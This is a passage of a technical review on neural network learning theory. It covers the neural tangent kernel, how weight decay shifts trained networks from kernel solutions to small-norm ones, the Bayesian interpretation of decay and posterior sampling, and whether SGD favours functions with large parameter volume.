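Their experiments also suggest that the kernel regime poorly describes successful image networks. Convolutional networks performed worse as the scale brought them closer to this regime. In a simpler test with 100 inputs and a target built from three hidden units, two-layer networks predicted worse with larger initial weights, until the networks matched the linearised model. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, challenges the usual view that hidden activations stay fixed in this regime, so the kernel may stay constant even when a network changes more internally than theorists have assumed.

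### Which functions the kernel favours

Suppose the initial output is zero and the training labels form an eigenvector of K(X, X) with eigenvalue k. Kernel ridge regression then outputs the labels multiplied by

k/(k + λ).

With λ = 1, the fitted proportion is 0.91 for k = 10, 0.50 for k = 1 and 0.09 for k = 0.1. Any other set of labels is a sum of eigenvectors, and each component shrinks by its own factor. Gradient flow without decay also fits the components with large eigenvalues first, as in linear regression.

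Suppose there are two training inputs, and the kernel is 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two, so the inputs are very similar. The label pattern (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.9, and the pattern (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the network fits 95% of the shared component of the labels but only 50% of the difference, because giving similar inputs different outputs requires a larger movement of the weights.

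In the kernel regime, a function is simpler if the parameters move less to produce it. If the initial output is zero, the smallest squared displacement that fits the labels is yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y. This equals the squared RKHS norm of the learned function, which is the kernel's measure of complexity. It is about 1.05 for the labels (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). As λ goes to zero, the network fits either set of labels exactly, and its predictions between the training points are those of the fitting function with the smallest RKHS norm.

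For common networks, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues are mostly smooth. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), Bietti and Mairal proved that the eigenvalues of two-layer fully connected networks fall as the frequency of the eigenfunction rises. The same pattern holds in deeper fully connected networks, which suggests that depth alone brings no benefit in this regime. The blog post *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* plots the eigenvectors for evenly spaced inputs on an interval, and after the first few, they look like sine waves.

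### Near-cubic splines from a network with one input

The clearest description of these functions is for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, analyse such a network without weight decay. They prove that with m hidden units, the trained function g differs by an amount of order 1/√m from the one that fits the data with the smallest value of

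∫ (1/ζ(x)) (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² dx.

The second derivative appears because each ReLU contributes a kink, a point where its slope changes. In this setting, almost all of the change in the output comes from changes to the output weights, which control how sharp the kinks are. The second derivative of the learned change at x is the combined change in sharpness of the kinks near x. Producing a bend with many kinks requires a smaller squared weight change than producing it with a few. The function ζ(x) measures how many kinks lie near x at the start of training, counting those from units with large input weights more heavily.

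The initial distribution therefore affects which function the network learns. If the input weights and biases are standard normal, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², and the penalty for the same second derivative is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0. If they are uniformly distributed and the biases have a wide enough range, ζ is constant over the data. The learned change is then the natural cubic spline, the curve through the data with the smallest total squared second derivative.

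For the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the natural cubic spline equals 0.69 at x = 0.5, where straight-line interpolation gives 0.5. The spline rounds off the peak because a sharp corner would have an infinite penalty. Minimising the norm of all the weights instead leads to linear splines, which have corners.

The theorem requires subtracting a suitable line from the labels before training. Adding a straight line to a function doesn't change the penalty, since the line's second derivative is zero, but a network has to change its weights to add one. Jin and Montúfar also find that after t steps, the network is close to a smoothing spline, which balances the squared error against the same penalty. The weight of the penalty falls as 1/t, so the function starts out very smooth and gradually bends to fit the data.

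### How constant decay shrinks the kernel

The kernel can stay constant under anchored decay, but ordinary decay substantially shrinks the weights from their initial size by time 1/λ. In a homogeneous network of degree L, the output gradients have degree L − 1 in the weights. If all the weights shrink by a factor exp(−λt), the kernel shrinks by a factor exp(−2(L − 1)λt), because it is a product of two gradients.

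Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020) derive this law for infinitely wide homogeneous networks in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*. At time 1/λ, the kernel of a two-layer network has fallen to 14% of its initial value, and that of a three-layer network to 2%. A linear model has L = 1, so its kernel stays constant. The derivation assumes a conjecture about wide networks that earlier work proved for polynomial activations and checked numerically for others.

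With squared loss, the output f along an eigenvector with initial eigenvalue k and label component y follows

df/dt = k exp(−2(L − 1)λt)(y − f) − Lλf.

If k is much larger than λ, the network first fits this component at about the rate of the linearised model. The kernel then weakens until it can no longer counteract the decay, and the output falls to zero. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari therefore expect performance to peak at a time of order 1/λ and then decline.

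A finite network need not collapse in this way. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network of width m, under the kernel scaling, is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. To output p > 0, it needs a squared norm of at least 2√m p, so the penalised loss is at least ½(p − 1)² + λ√m p. The best output is 1 − λ√m, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 0.001, the best output is 0.9 for a width of 10,000 and zero for any width above a million. So at a fixed λ, the best output is zero once the network is wide enough, but at a fixed width, a small enough λ lets the network fit the data almost perfectly.

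Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari also expect the collapse to stop at finite width. They trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000 on images of odd and even digits. Its training loss followed the infinite-width prediction past the minimum, then departed from it. The collapse also depends on the scaling. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), a non-trivial end point is possible under μP, a scaling that lets features change at infinite width.

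The time scale 1/λ also appeared in practical networks. For a fully connected network on MNIST and for convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10, the number of steps needed to reach the best test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). When training time was increased in proportion to 1/λ, accuracy levelled off as λ became small and was often better than with no decay. When the number of steps was fixed, making λ too small reduced accuracy.

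Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari turned this into a rule for choosing λ. They trained a residual network for two epochs with a large λ of 0.01, then multiplied λ by the epoch time at which accuracy peaked to get about 0.0066. Dividing this product by the planned number of training epochs gave a λ whose accuracy was within 0.4% of that achieved with the tuned λ. These experiments support the 1/λ time scale more than the proposed mechanism, since several networks were far from the kernel regime.

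### From the kernel solution to a small-norm solution

If the decay is weak enough for the network to keep fitting its data, the network first reaches the kernel solution and then moves to another interpolating solution. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* for smooth homogeneous networks with zero initial output. The initial weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large number α, and λ falls as a power of α. For regression, they also assume that the output gradients at the training examples are linearly independent.

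For any constant c between 0 and 1, the predictions at time (1 − c) ln(α)/λ approach those of kernel regression with the initial NTK as α grows. At some time between ln(α)/λ and (1 + c) ln(α)/λ, the weights come close to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the norm over all interpolating solutions. This point need not have the smallest norm. The same is true in the two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues (2025), which requires neither homogeneity nor a large initialisation.

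The network keeps making the kernel method's predictions as the weights begin to shrink, because they all shrink by the same factor and hardly change direction. This multiplies the whole kernel by one number, which cancels in K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y. The weights have size α exp(−λt), so by time ln(α)/λ their size has fallen from α to 1. Fitting the data then requires changes as large as the weights themselves, so the linearisation fails.

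A small regression problem shows the change. Each coefficient of a linear model is cⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and fitting the training example requires c₁ + 2c₂ = 1, as in Zhao's example. All the weights start at α = 10. The loss gradient leaves each product uⱼvⱼ unchanged, but weight decay shrinks it, so at time t it equals α² exp(−2λt). In the limit of very small λ, these products and the training constraint determine the coefficients.

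| Time, in units of 1/λ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.477 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.491 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.499 |

The model moves from the minimum-norm solution for plain coefficients to the one for squared weights. At α = 1,000,000, the same change would happen 11.5 units later and take no longer. The transition in the theorem is therefore sharp in the sense that it is short compared with the time before it, although it still takes a few multiples of 1/λ.

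Lyu and colleagues also apply their theorem to completing a symmetric matrix, represented as UUᵀ − VVᵀ with U and V starting at multiples of the identity. At this initialization, the kernel between two different entries is zero unless they are mirror images across the diagonal. An observed entry therefore affects the kernel method's predictions only for that entry and its mirror image, and the method fills the remaining entries with zero.

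One experiment tested this on a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank 1, training on 5% of the entries. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, gradient descent fitted the training entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula ln(α)/(ηλ) puts the start of the transition at 230,000 steps, which is the right order of magnitude. With enough observed entries and a slightly perturbed starting point, gradient flow at a fixed λ provably reaches a global minimum close to the true low-rank matrix eventually.

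Like the theorem of Boursier and colleagues, this one excludes ReLU networks, but a two-layer ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97 behaved similarly. With η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, it reached perfect training accuracy within a million steps, while its test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten million steps, when ηλ times the number of steps was about 2. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump. Without decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

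A network that departs from the kernel solution can need far less data. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task with d inputs for which any method based on the NTK needs at least on the order of d² examples. The network at the global minimum of the loss with a weak decay penalty learns the same task from a number of examples proportional to d, but ordinary gradient descent may not find that minimum.

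Longer training with decay can also reduce test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suits the kernel solution, with two classes separated by a wide gap in a direction that involves many inputs. The same kind of network as in the small regression example first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training with decay, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing.

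## Is the trained network the answer that Bayesian inference would give?

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so training with decay looks like Bayesian inference. In a linear model, training with decay gives exactly the posterior mean. In a neural network, how well the result matches Bayesian inference depends on which layers are trained, whether training includes noise, and what we want to know about the posterior.

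### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Suppose each label equals the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to the probability of the labels times the prior density. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(θ; xᵢ))² + (1/2τ²)‖θ‖².

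Multiplying this by σ² does not move its minimum. The result is the summed squared loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², with

λ = σ²/τ².

The weights that minimise the penalised loss are therefore the most probable weights given the data, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. If the loss is averaged over the n training examples instead of summed, the matching decay is σ²/(nτ²), which decreases as the training set grows. Anchored decay corresponds in the same way to a prior centred on the initial weights.

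The decay strength λ fixes only the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. A noise variance of 0.01 with a prior variance of 1 gives the same MAP estimate as a noise variance of 1 with a prior variance of 100. In a linear model, however, the posterior variances are 100 times as large in the second case, so knowing λ is not enough to determine how uncertain the predictions are.

### The MAP weights, the posterior mean and a posterior sample

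A posterior is a distribution, and there are several ways to get a single function from it. We can take the function that the MAP weights compute, average the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability (the posterior mean function), or draw one weight setting at random from the posterior (a posterior sample). If the prior and the noise model are right, the mean has the lowest expected squared error, and the spread of many samples measures the uncertainty.

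In the earlier two-weight example, with a prior variance of 1 and vanishing noise, all the posterior probability lies on the line of points (0.5 + c, 0.5 − c). The squared norm on this line is 0.5 + 2c², so c is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½. The MAP weights and the posterior mean weights are both (0.5, 0.5), and they predict 0.5 at the new input (1, 0). A posterior sample predicts 0.5 + c at that input, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

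The posterior over the weights of a linear model is Gaussian, and a Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the MAP estimate is the posterior mean. The outputs are linear in the weights, so the mean weights also compute the mean function. Gradient flow with weight decay converges from any starting weights to the ridge estimate, which is the MAP estimate, so it learns the posterior mean function.

### Why the most probable weights need not give the most probable function

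In a non-linear model, the MAP estimate depends on the choice of coordinates. A probability density measures probability per unit of some coordinate, and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others. This can move the density's peak even though the probability of every event stays the same.

The model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x shows how large this effect can be. Its function depends only on the slope c = θ₁θ₂. If the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, then the decay is λ = 0.01. The smallest squared norm of weights with slope c is 2|c|, so the slope at the MAP weights minimises ½(c − 1)² + 0.01|c| and is 0.99.

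The same posterior can also be described as a distribution over c. The prior density of c, a product of two standard normal variables, is infinite at zero because slopes near zero come from long strips of weight pairs along both axes. The data multiply this density at c = 0 by exp(−50), which is tiny but positive, so the posterior density there is still infinite and the most probable slope is zero. Hardly any probability lies near zero, though, and the posterior mean slope is about 0.986 in both descriptions.

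*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) examines this mismatch in neural networks and finds benefits and drawbacks in learning the most probable function. The slope example shows why one might hesitate to learn that function. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) instead uses Riemannian geometry to define a MAP estimate that is the same in all coordinates, as the posterior mean function already is.

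### Random starts as posterior samples

In the two-weight example, gradient flow without decay corrects the sum of the weights and doesn't change their difference. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, half of their difference is Gaussian with variance ½, which is exactly the distribution of c in the posterior. Each run therefore ends at a posterior sample. For example, a run that starts at (2, 0) ends at (1.5, −0.5), the sample with c = 1.

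This works for any linear model with noise-free labels. The data fix the weights along some directions in weight space, and the posterior along the remaining directions is the same as the prior. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented the method as "sample-then-optimize" at the 2017 workshop Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits the idea to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010.

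Noisy labels require adding fresh noise of variance σ² to every label and training with anchored decay of strength σ²/τ² towards the random start. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes the resulting sample as the prior draw plus a correction that depends on how badly that draw fits the noisy labels.

Ordinary weight decay removes the randomness that comes from the starting weights. In the two-weight example with very small λ, the standard deviation of the prediction at (1, 0) across random starts is 0.71 soon after the model fits the data, 0.26 at time 1/λ, and eventually zero. So training a linear model without decay gives a posterior sample, while training it with decay for long enough gives the posterior mean.

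### The Gaussian process of a wide network

The output of a wide network with random weights is a sum of many small contributions. By the central limit theorem, its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the width grows. The random network is then a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with exactly this property. Its kernel is

Q(x, x′) = E[f₀(x)f₀(x′)],

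where E is the average over the random weights. If the distribution of the initial weights also serves as the prior, Bayesian inference with noise-free labels predicts the mean and variance

Q(x, X)Q(X, X)⁻¹y and Q(x, x) − Q(x, X)Q(X, X)⁻¹Q(X, x).

If gradient flow without decay trains only the last layer of such a network, the hidden layers supply fixed random features and the network is linear in the trained weights. Lee and colleagues show that the trained function is then a sample from this posterior in the limit of infinite width. Training the last layer is enough because, in this limit, the posterior over functions depends on the hidden layers only through Q, which the data do not change. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) reviews the version with noisy observations and regularised training.

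Weight decay on all layers gives a very different answer from Bayesian inference. In the earlier example, a two-layer ReLU network of width m under the kernel scaling is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. At λ = 0.001, its penalised loss is lowest at an output of zero once m exceeds a million. The matching Bayesian model, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.001, has Q(1, 1) = 0.5, so its posterior mean output is 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998.

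The gap arises because the prior's density is highest at zero weights, but almost all of its probability lies at squared norms close to 2m. From there, small coordinated changes to many weights are enough to fit the label. The MAP estimate doesn't account for that region, so in a very wide network it can give almost no information about what Bayesian inference would predict.

### Training every layer

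When all layers train without decay in the kernel regime, the final function is a random initial function plus a correction through the NTK, K. Its average over random starts is K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y. Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that the variance around this average is

Q(x, x) − 2K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Q(X, x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Q(X, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x).

Both kernels appear because Q describes the randomness at initialization and K describes how training changes the function. The trained networks still form a Gaussian process, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. A possible exception is when Q and K are proportional, as in a network with linear activations and no biases.

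He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the failure to missing variance at the start. The NTK is the sum of Q, which comes from the last layer's weights, and a second kernel from all the earlier layers. The initial function has only the variance of Q. Their remedy adds a fixed random function to the network's output before training:

δ(x) = ∇f(θ₀; x)·θ*.

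Here θ* is a second, independent draw of initial weights with its last layer set to zero. In a very wide network, δ has exactly the missing kernel, so f₀ + δ has kernel K. Because δ does not depend on the trainable weights, adding it leaves their gradients unchanged. Gradient flow then produces a sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel K. For noisy labels, He and colleagues add noise to the labels and use anchored decay, as in a linear model.

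An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network without biases illustrates the size of the correction. Suppose the training input is a unit vector with label 1, and the test input is a unit vector at 60 degrees to it. Then Q is 0.5 between an input and itself and 0.30 between the two inputs, and K is 1 and 0.47 respectively.

| Training without decay | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (the network's own posterior) | 0.61 | 0.31 |
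| All layers | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| All layers, with δ added | 0.47 | 0.78 |

A prior kernel proportional to K would give the right mean for ordinary training of all layers. To match the variance as well, the kernel would have to be 0.42K for this test input but 0.47K for one at 90 degrees, so no single multiple of K works for both.

He and colleagues prove that the predictions of corrected networks always have at least as much spread as those of ordinary ones. They tested this with ensembles, groups of networks trained from different random starts. On a regression task with one input and 20 training points, only the corrected ensemble matched the exact posterior variance. In an ensemble of ten networks trained on MNIST digits, the correction raised the test error by about 0.2%. But on a mix of MNIST and unfamiliar images, it cut the error among predictions with at least 60% confidence by more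 than 15%. They found no clear difference of this kind when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mix of CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers.

The correction makes the trained networks Bayesian by changing the prior. A Gaussian process with kernel K is a legitimate prior, but not the distribution of functions that the network computes at initialisation. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* similarly changes the prior for networks that learn features. It replaces the Gaussian process with a "Riemannian Gibbs process", a prior built from distances along the curved flow manifold so that it agrees with gradient flow.

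### Adding noise to the flow

Noise during training gives a more direct route to the network's own posterior. Langevin dynamics adds a random kick to every weight at each moment:

dθ = −∇F_λ(θ) dt + √(2T) dW.

Here F_λ is the summed loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², W is Brownian motion (continuous random movement with independent increments), and the temperature T sets the size of the noise. In discrete time, each step adds Gaussian noise of variance 2Tη to each weight.

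The probability density p of the weights then follows the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇F_λ + T∇p).

The first term carries probability downhill and the second spreads it out. They cancel when T∇p = −p∇F_λ, which means that the gradient of ln p is −∇F_λ/T. The stationary distribution is therefore

p(θ) ∝ exp(−F_λ(θ)/T).

The loss in the exponent corresponds to label noise of variance T, and the weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior of variance T/λ. The ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance is again λ. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) uses this correspondence to treat noisy training of finite networks as exact Bayesian inference. Without decay there would usually be no stationary distribution, because the noise would keep pushing the weights further along the zero-loss set.

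When a very wide network undergoes Langevin training, the NTK governs its early dynamics and Q governs its equilibrium, as *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) describes for a two-layer network. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is also noisy, because each step uses only part of the data. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cites work suggesting that stochastic gradient descent approximately reaches the Langevin equilibrium at low learning rates. This is a strong claim, because minibatch noise, unlike Langevin noise, varies with the weights.

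The limit as T goes to zero depends on how λ changes with T. If λ stays fixed, the prior variance T/λ also goes to zero, and the distribution concentrates on the global minimum of F_λ, the MAP estimate. In the two-weight example, this is a single point near (0.5, 0.5). If λ shrinks in proportion to T, the prior variance stays constant, and the limit is a distribution spread over the zero-loss set. In the example, this is a Gaussian distribution along the whole line.

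The first limit also differs from switching off the noise. In the model f(x) = θ₁(1 + θ₂)x, very weak decay left the weights on the branch with the larger norm. To reach the better branch, the weights must pass through an output of zero, where the loss is 0.5. The typical time to cross grows like exp(0.5/T), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at T = 0.01. Equilibrium at a low temperature gives the MAP estimate in theory, but training may never reach that equilibrium.

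### Kernels that adapt to the data

When a network learns features, neither Q nor the initial NTK describes its predictions. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan derive two kernels to replace them in infinitely wide networks, one for Bayesian sampling and one for gradient flow with weight decay. The Langevin set-up comes from *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022).

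Their networks of width N divide the output by γ₀N, where γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning, and multiply the loss gradient by γ₀²N. With inverse temperature β = 1/T and a decay of λ/β, the stationary distribution is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−βγ₀²N F(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖²),

where F is the loss without the penalty. The prior variance is now 1/λ. Typical outputs under this prior have size 1/√N, so a label of size 1 lies about √N prior standard deviations from zero. The assumed noise is just as small, and the posterior can fit such labels only by changing the hidden features. This is exact Bayesian inference, but for a prior over functions and a noise level that both shrink with width.

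For squared loss, the Bayesian prediction is

f(x) = Φ(x, X)(Φ(X, X) + (λ/β)I)⁻¹y,

where Φ(x, x′) is the average product of the last hidden layer's activations at two inputs. The kernel Φ solves a min-max problem whose objective contains the term

(γ₀²/2) yᵀ(I/β + Φ/λ)⁻¹y.

This term is small for kernels that make the labels easy to fit, and the other terms penalise departures from the prior. As γ₀ goes to zero, Φ returns to its value under the prior. In deep linear networks, the change can be calculated explicitly. With two hidden layers, uncorrelated inputs, λ = 1, γ₀ = 1 and no noise, the kernel's strength along the labels rises from 1 to 1.47 in the first hidden layer and to 2.15 in the second, while its strength in other directions stays at 1.

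For gradient flow, let λ be the decay itself. As before, the weights at the end of training equal (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ). Taking the inner product with ∇f(x) and using Euler's relation for a network of degree L gives

f(x) = K(x, X)(K(X, X) + λL I)⁻¹y,

where K is the NTK at the end of training. The initial function f₀ has disappeared. In a test with two-layer networks of width 5,000 and 300 CIFAR-10 images, this formula matched the trained network when there was decay and failed when there was none. It offers no shortcut, because K depends on the path of training, and Lauditi and colleagues have to simulate the evolution of the features to find it.

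A two-layer linear network with the single training example x = 1, y = 1 allows a direct comparison. With a prior variance of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the decay is 0.1 in both cases. Solving the equations for each case gives the following outputs at the training input.

| Feature-learning strength γ₀ | Posterior mean | Gradient flow with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
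| 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The flow ends at 1 − λ/γ₀, or at zero if that is negative. Setting γ₀ = 1/√m gives the earlier result 1 − λ√m, so the large gap at weak feature learning is the gap between the MAP estimate and the posterior mean. Strong feature learning nearly eliminates this gap in this example. The distribution of the hidden features can still differ from the posterior's, because the result of the flow depends partly on the initial weights. When Lauditi and colleagues drew the initial weights of a linear network from a Laplace distribution, the hidden activations did not become Gaussian by the end of training, as they would under the posterior.

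They also compared the predictors on images of airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with γ₀ = 0.3. The paper plots the test losses of the two adaptive predictors as separate curves but does not give a number for the gap between them. Both adaptive predictors had lower test loss than the fixed kernel Q on larger training sets. The fixed kernel did better on some small training sets, which the paper attributes to overfitting by the networks that learn features.

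## Do small weights and large parameter volume favour the same functions?

Two common explanations are offered for why networks tend to learn simple functions. One is that small weights are enough to compute a simple function, so weight decay favours it. The other is that many weight settings compute a simple function, so training from a random start may be more likely to end at one. A function's parameter volume is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it. The MAP estimate favours functions that small weights can compute, while the Bayesian posterior favours functions with a large parameter volume.

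### A product of two weights

The earlier product of two weights, f(x) = uvx with independent standard normal u and v, is the smallest model in which the criteria differ. Weights with slope c = uv have a squared norm u² + v² of at least 2|c|. The Gaussian density of the weights is proportional to exp(−½(u² + v²)), so its maximum over weights with slope c is proportional to exp(−|c|).

The actual density of the slope adds up all the weight pairs that produce it. If |u| = √|c| exp(t/2) and |v| = √|c| exp(−t/2), then t measures how unevenly the two weights share the product, and half the squared norm is |c| cosh t. The density is therefore

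p(c) = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ exp(−|c| cosh t) dt = K₀(|c|)/π,

where K₀ is the modified Bessel function of the second kind of order zero. At t = 0 the integrand is exp(−|c|), the score of the smallest weights.

From c = 1 to c = 3, the norm score falls by a factor of about 7.4 and the density by about 12.1. The density falls faster because uneven pairs become less probable relative to even ones as the slope grows, so fewer of them contribute. Near zero the density grows without bound, whereas the norm score never exceeds 1. Slopes within 0.01 of zero have a total probability of 3.6%, compared with 1.0% if the density were ½ exp(−|c|).

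### The effect of adding hidden units

With m hidden units, the model is f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ)x. The smallest squared norm for slope c is still 2|c|, so the norm score is the same at every width. The density depends strongly on width, because the variance of a random slope is m.

| Hidden units | Fall in norm score from c = 1 to c = 3 | Fall in density from c = 1 to c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 12.1 |
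| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 1.04 |

With two hidden units the density is exactly ½ exp(−|c|), so the criteria agree. With 100 units, a slope of 3 is almost as likely as a slope of 1.

Favouring small weights and favouring large parameter volume can lead to very different predictions. Suppose one hidden unit reads the first input and 100 hidden units read the second, so the model is f(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where c₁ is one product of weights and c₂ is a sum of 100 products. The only training example is x = (1.1, 1) with y = 10. The minimum-norm solution is c₁ = 9.09 and c₂ = 0, because the first input is slightly larger, so a smaller slope fits the example. But when the weights are random, c₂ typically has size 10 and c₁ has size 1, so c₂ is large in most of the parameter volume that fits the example. The posterior means are about c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 9.9.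 At the new input (1, 0), the small-norm function predicts 9.1 and the posterior mean predicts 0.1. Both functions rely almost entirely on one input, so neither is clearly simpler.

In this example, gradient flow without decay favours the same functions as large parameter volume. The 100 units together respond to the loss about 100 times as strongly as the single unit, so the final c₁, averaged over random starts, is also about 0.1. Very weak decay then moves the weights to the minimum-norm solution, but this takes many multiples of 1/λ.

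### Does SGD find functions in proportion to their volume?

The density of a continuous quantity such as a slope depends on the choice of coordinates. Classification on a fixed set of inputs avoids this problem, because each labelling of the inputs has an ordinary probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used this setting to test whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds each function with about the same probability that the Bayesian posterior assigns to it.

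They defined a function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 images with two possible labels. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training set. To estimate how often training finds each function, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts and counted how many found each one. They normally stopped training a network as soon as it classified the whole training set correctly. They used the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network for the Bayesian probabilities.

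Their main test trained a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images and squared loss. A million samples from each method had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities of a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

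The agreement also held, though less closely in some cases, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, an LSTM (a network that reads sequences) on film reviews, and a fully connected network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had smaller effects. For example, with the Adam optimiser on MNIST, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

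Mingard and colleagues conclude that the map from weights to functions is the main source of the bias, and that SGD adds only second-order corrections. They reason that if the parameter volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, then their basins, the sets of starting weights that lead to each function, should differ in size in roughly the same way, even if training distorts them somewhat.

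This no longer held in one of their own tests, in which they randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels. The functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Noisy labels make the posterior less concentrated, so differences in volume no longer outweigh the other influences on training.

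The close match on clean labels is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper finds that errors on different test images are nearly independent, and that some images are much harder than others. The error rates on single images therefore roughly determine the probability of a whole labelling. Two accurate methods that make most of their errors on the same few images will agree on the most probable functions, even if they work very differently.

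Gradient flow matched the Bayesian posterior less closely than SGD did. The paper also used the NTK to sample the functions that gradient flow would learn in a very wide network. These functions covered 77.5% of the Bayesian probability but only 65.8% of the SGD runs, although the average error was similar, at 1.69%. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the infinitesimal learning rate may explain the weaker match. Another reason is that training all the layers of a wide network by gradient flow does not in general sample from the network's own posterior, so there was no reason to expect an exact match.

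### Volume and complexity for Boolean functions

These experiments compare two probabilities. Separate studies test whether functions with a large volume are simple, usually with Boolean functions, which map n binary inputs to a single 0 or 1. With n = 7 there are 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a bias of this kind towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same label. In a single threshold unit without a bias term, every possible number of 1s in the output is equally likely. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128, since all seven weights have to be negative. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be 3 × 10⁻³⁹. In infinitely wide networks, the bias towards such functions grows with the number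 of ReLU layers.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured complexity more broadly. They wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and computed its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low if the string consists largely of repeated patterns. They then drew the weights of a ten-layer network with tanh activations and hidden width 40 at random 100 million times. The probability of a function fell roughly as

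P(f) ∝ 2^(−aK),

where K is its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The exponent a was close to 1 when the standard deviation of the weights was 1.

There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). If a = 1, the growing number of functions cancels the falling probability of each, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If a = 0.8, the total probability at K = 100 is 65,536 times as large as at K = 20, even though each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one. Individual simple functions can therefore have the largest volumes while a random network almost always computes a complex function.

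Larger random weights weaken the bias towards simple functions in tanh networks, because small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer. When the weights had a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability. After training on half of the 128 inputs, networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on the other half when the target was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was very complex.

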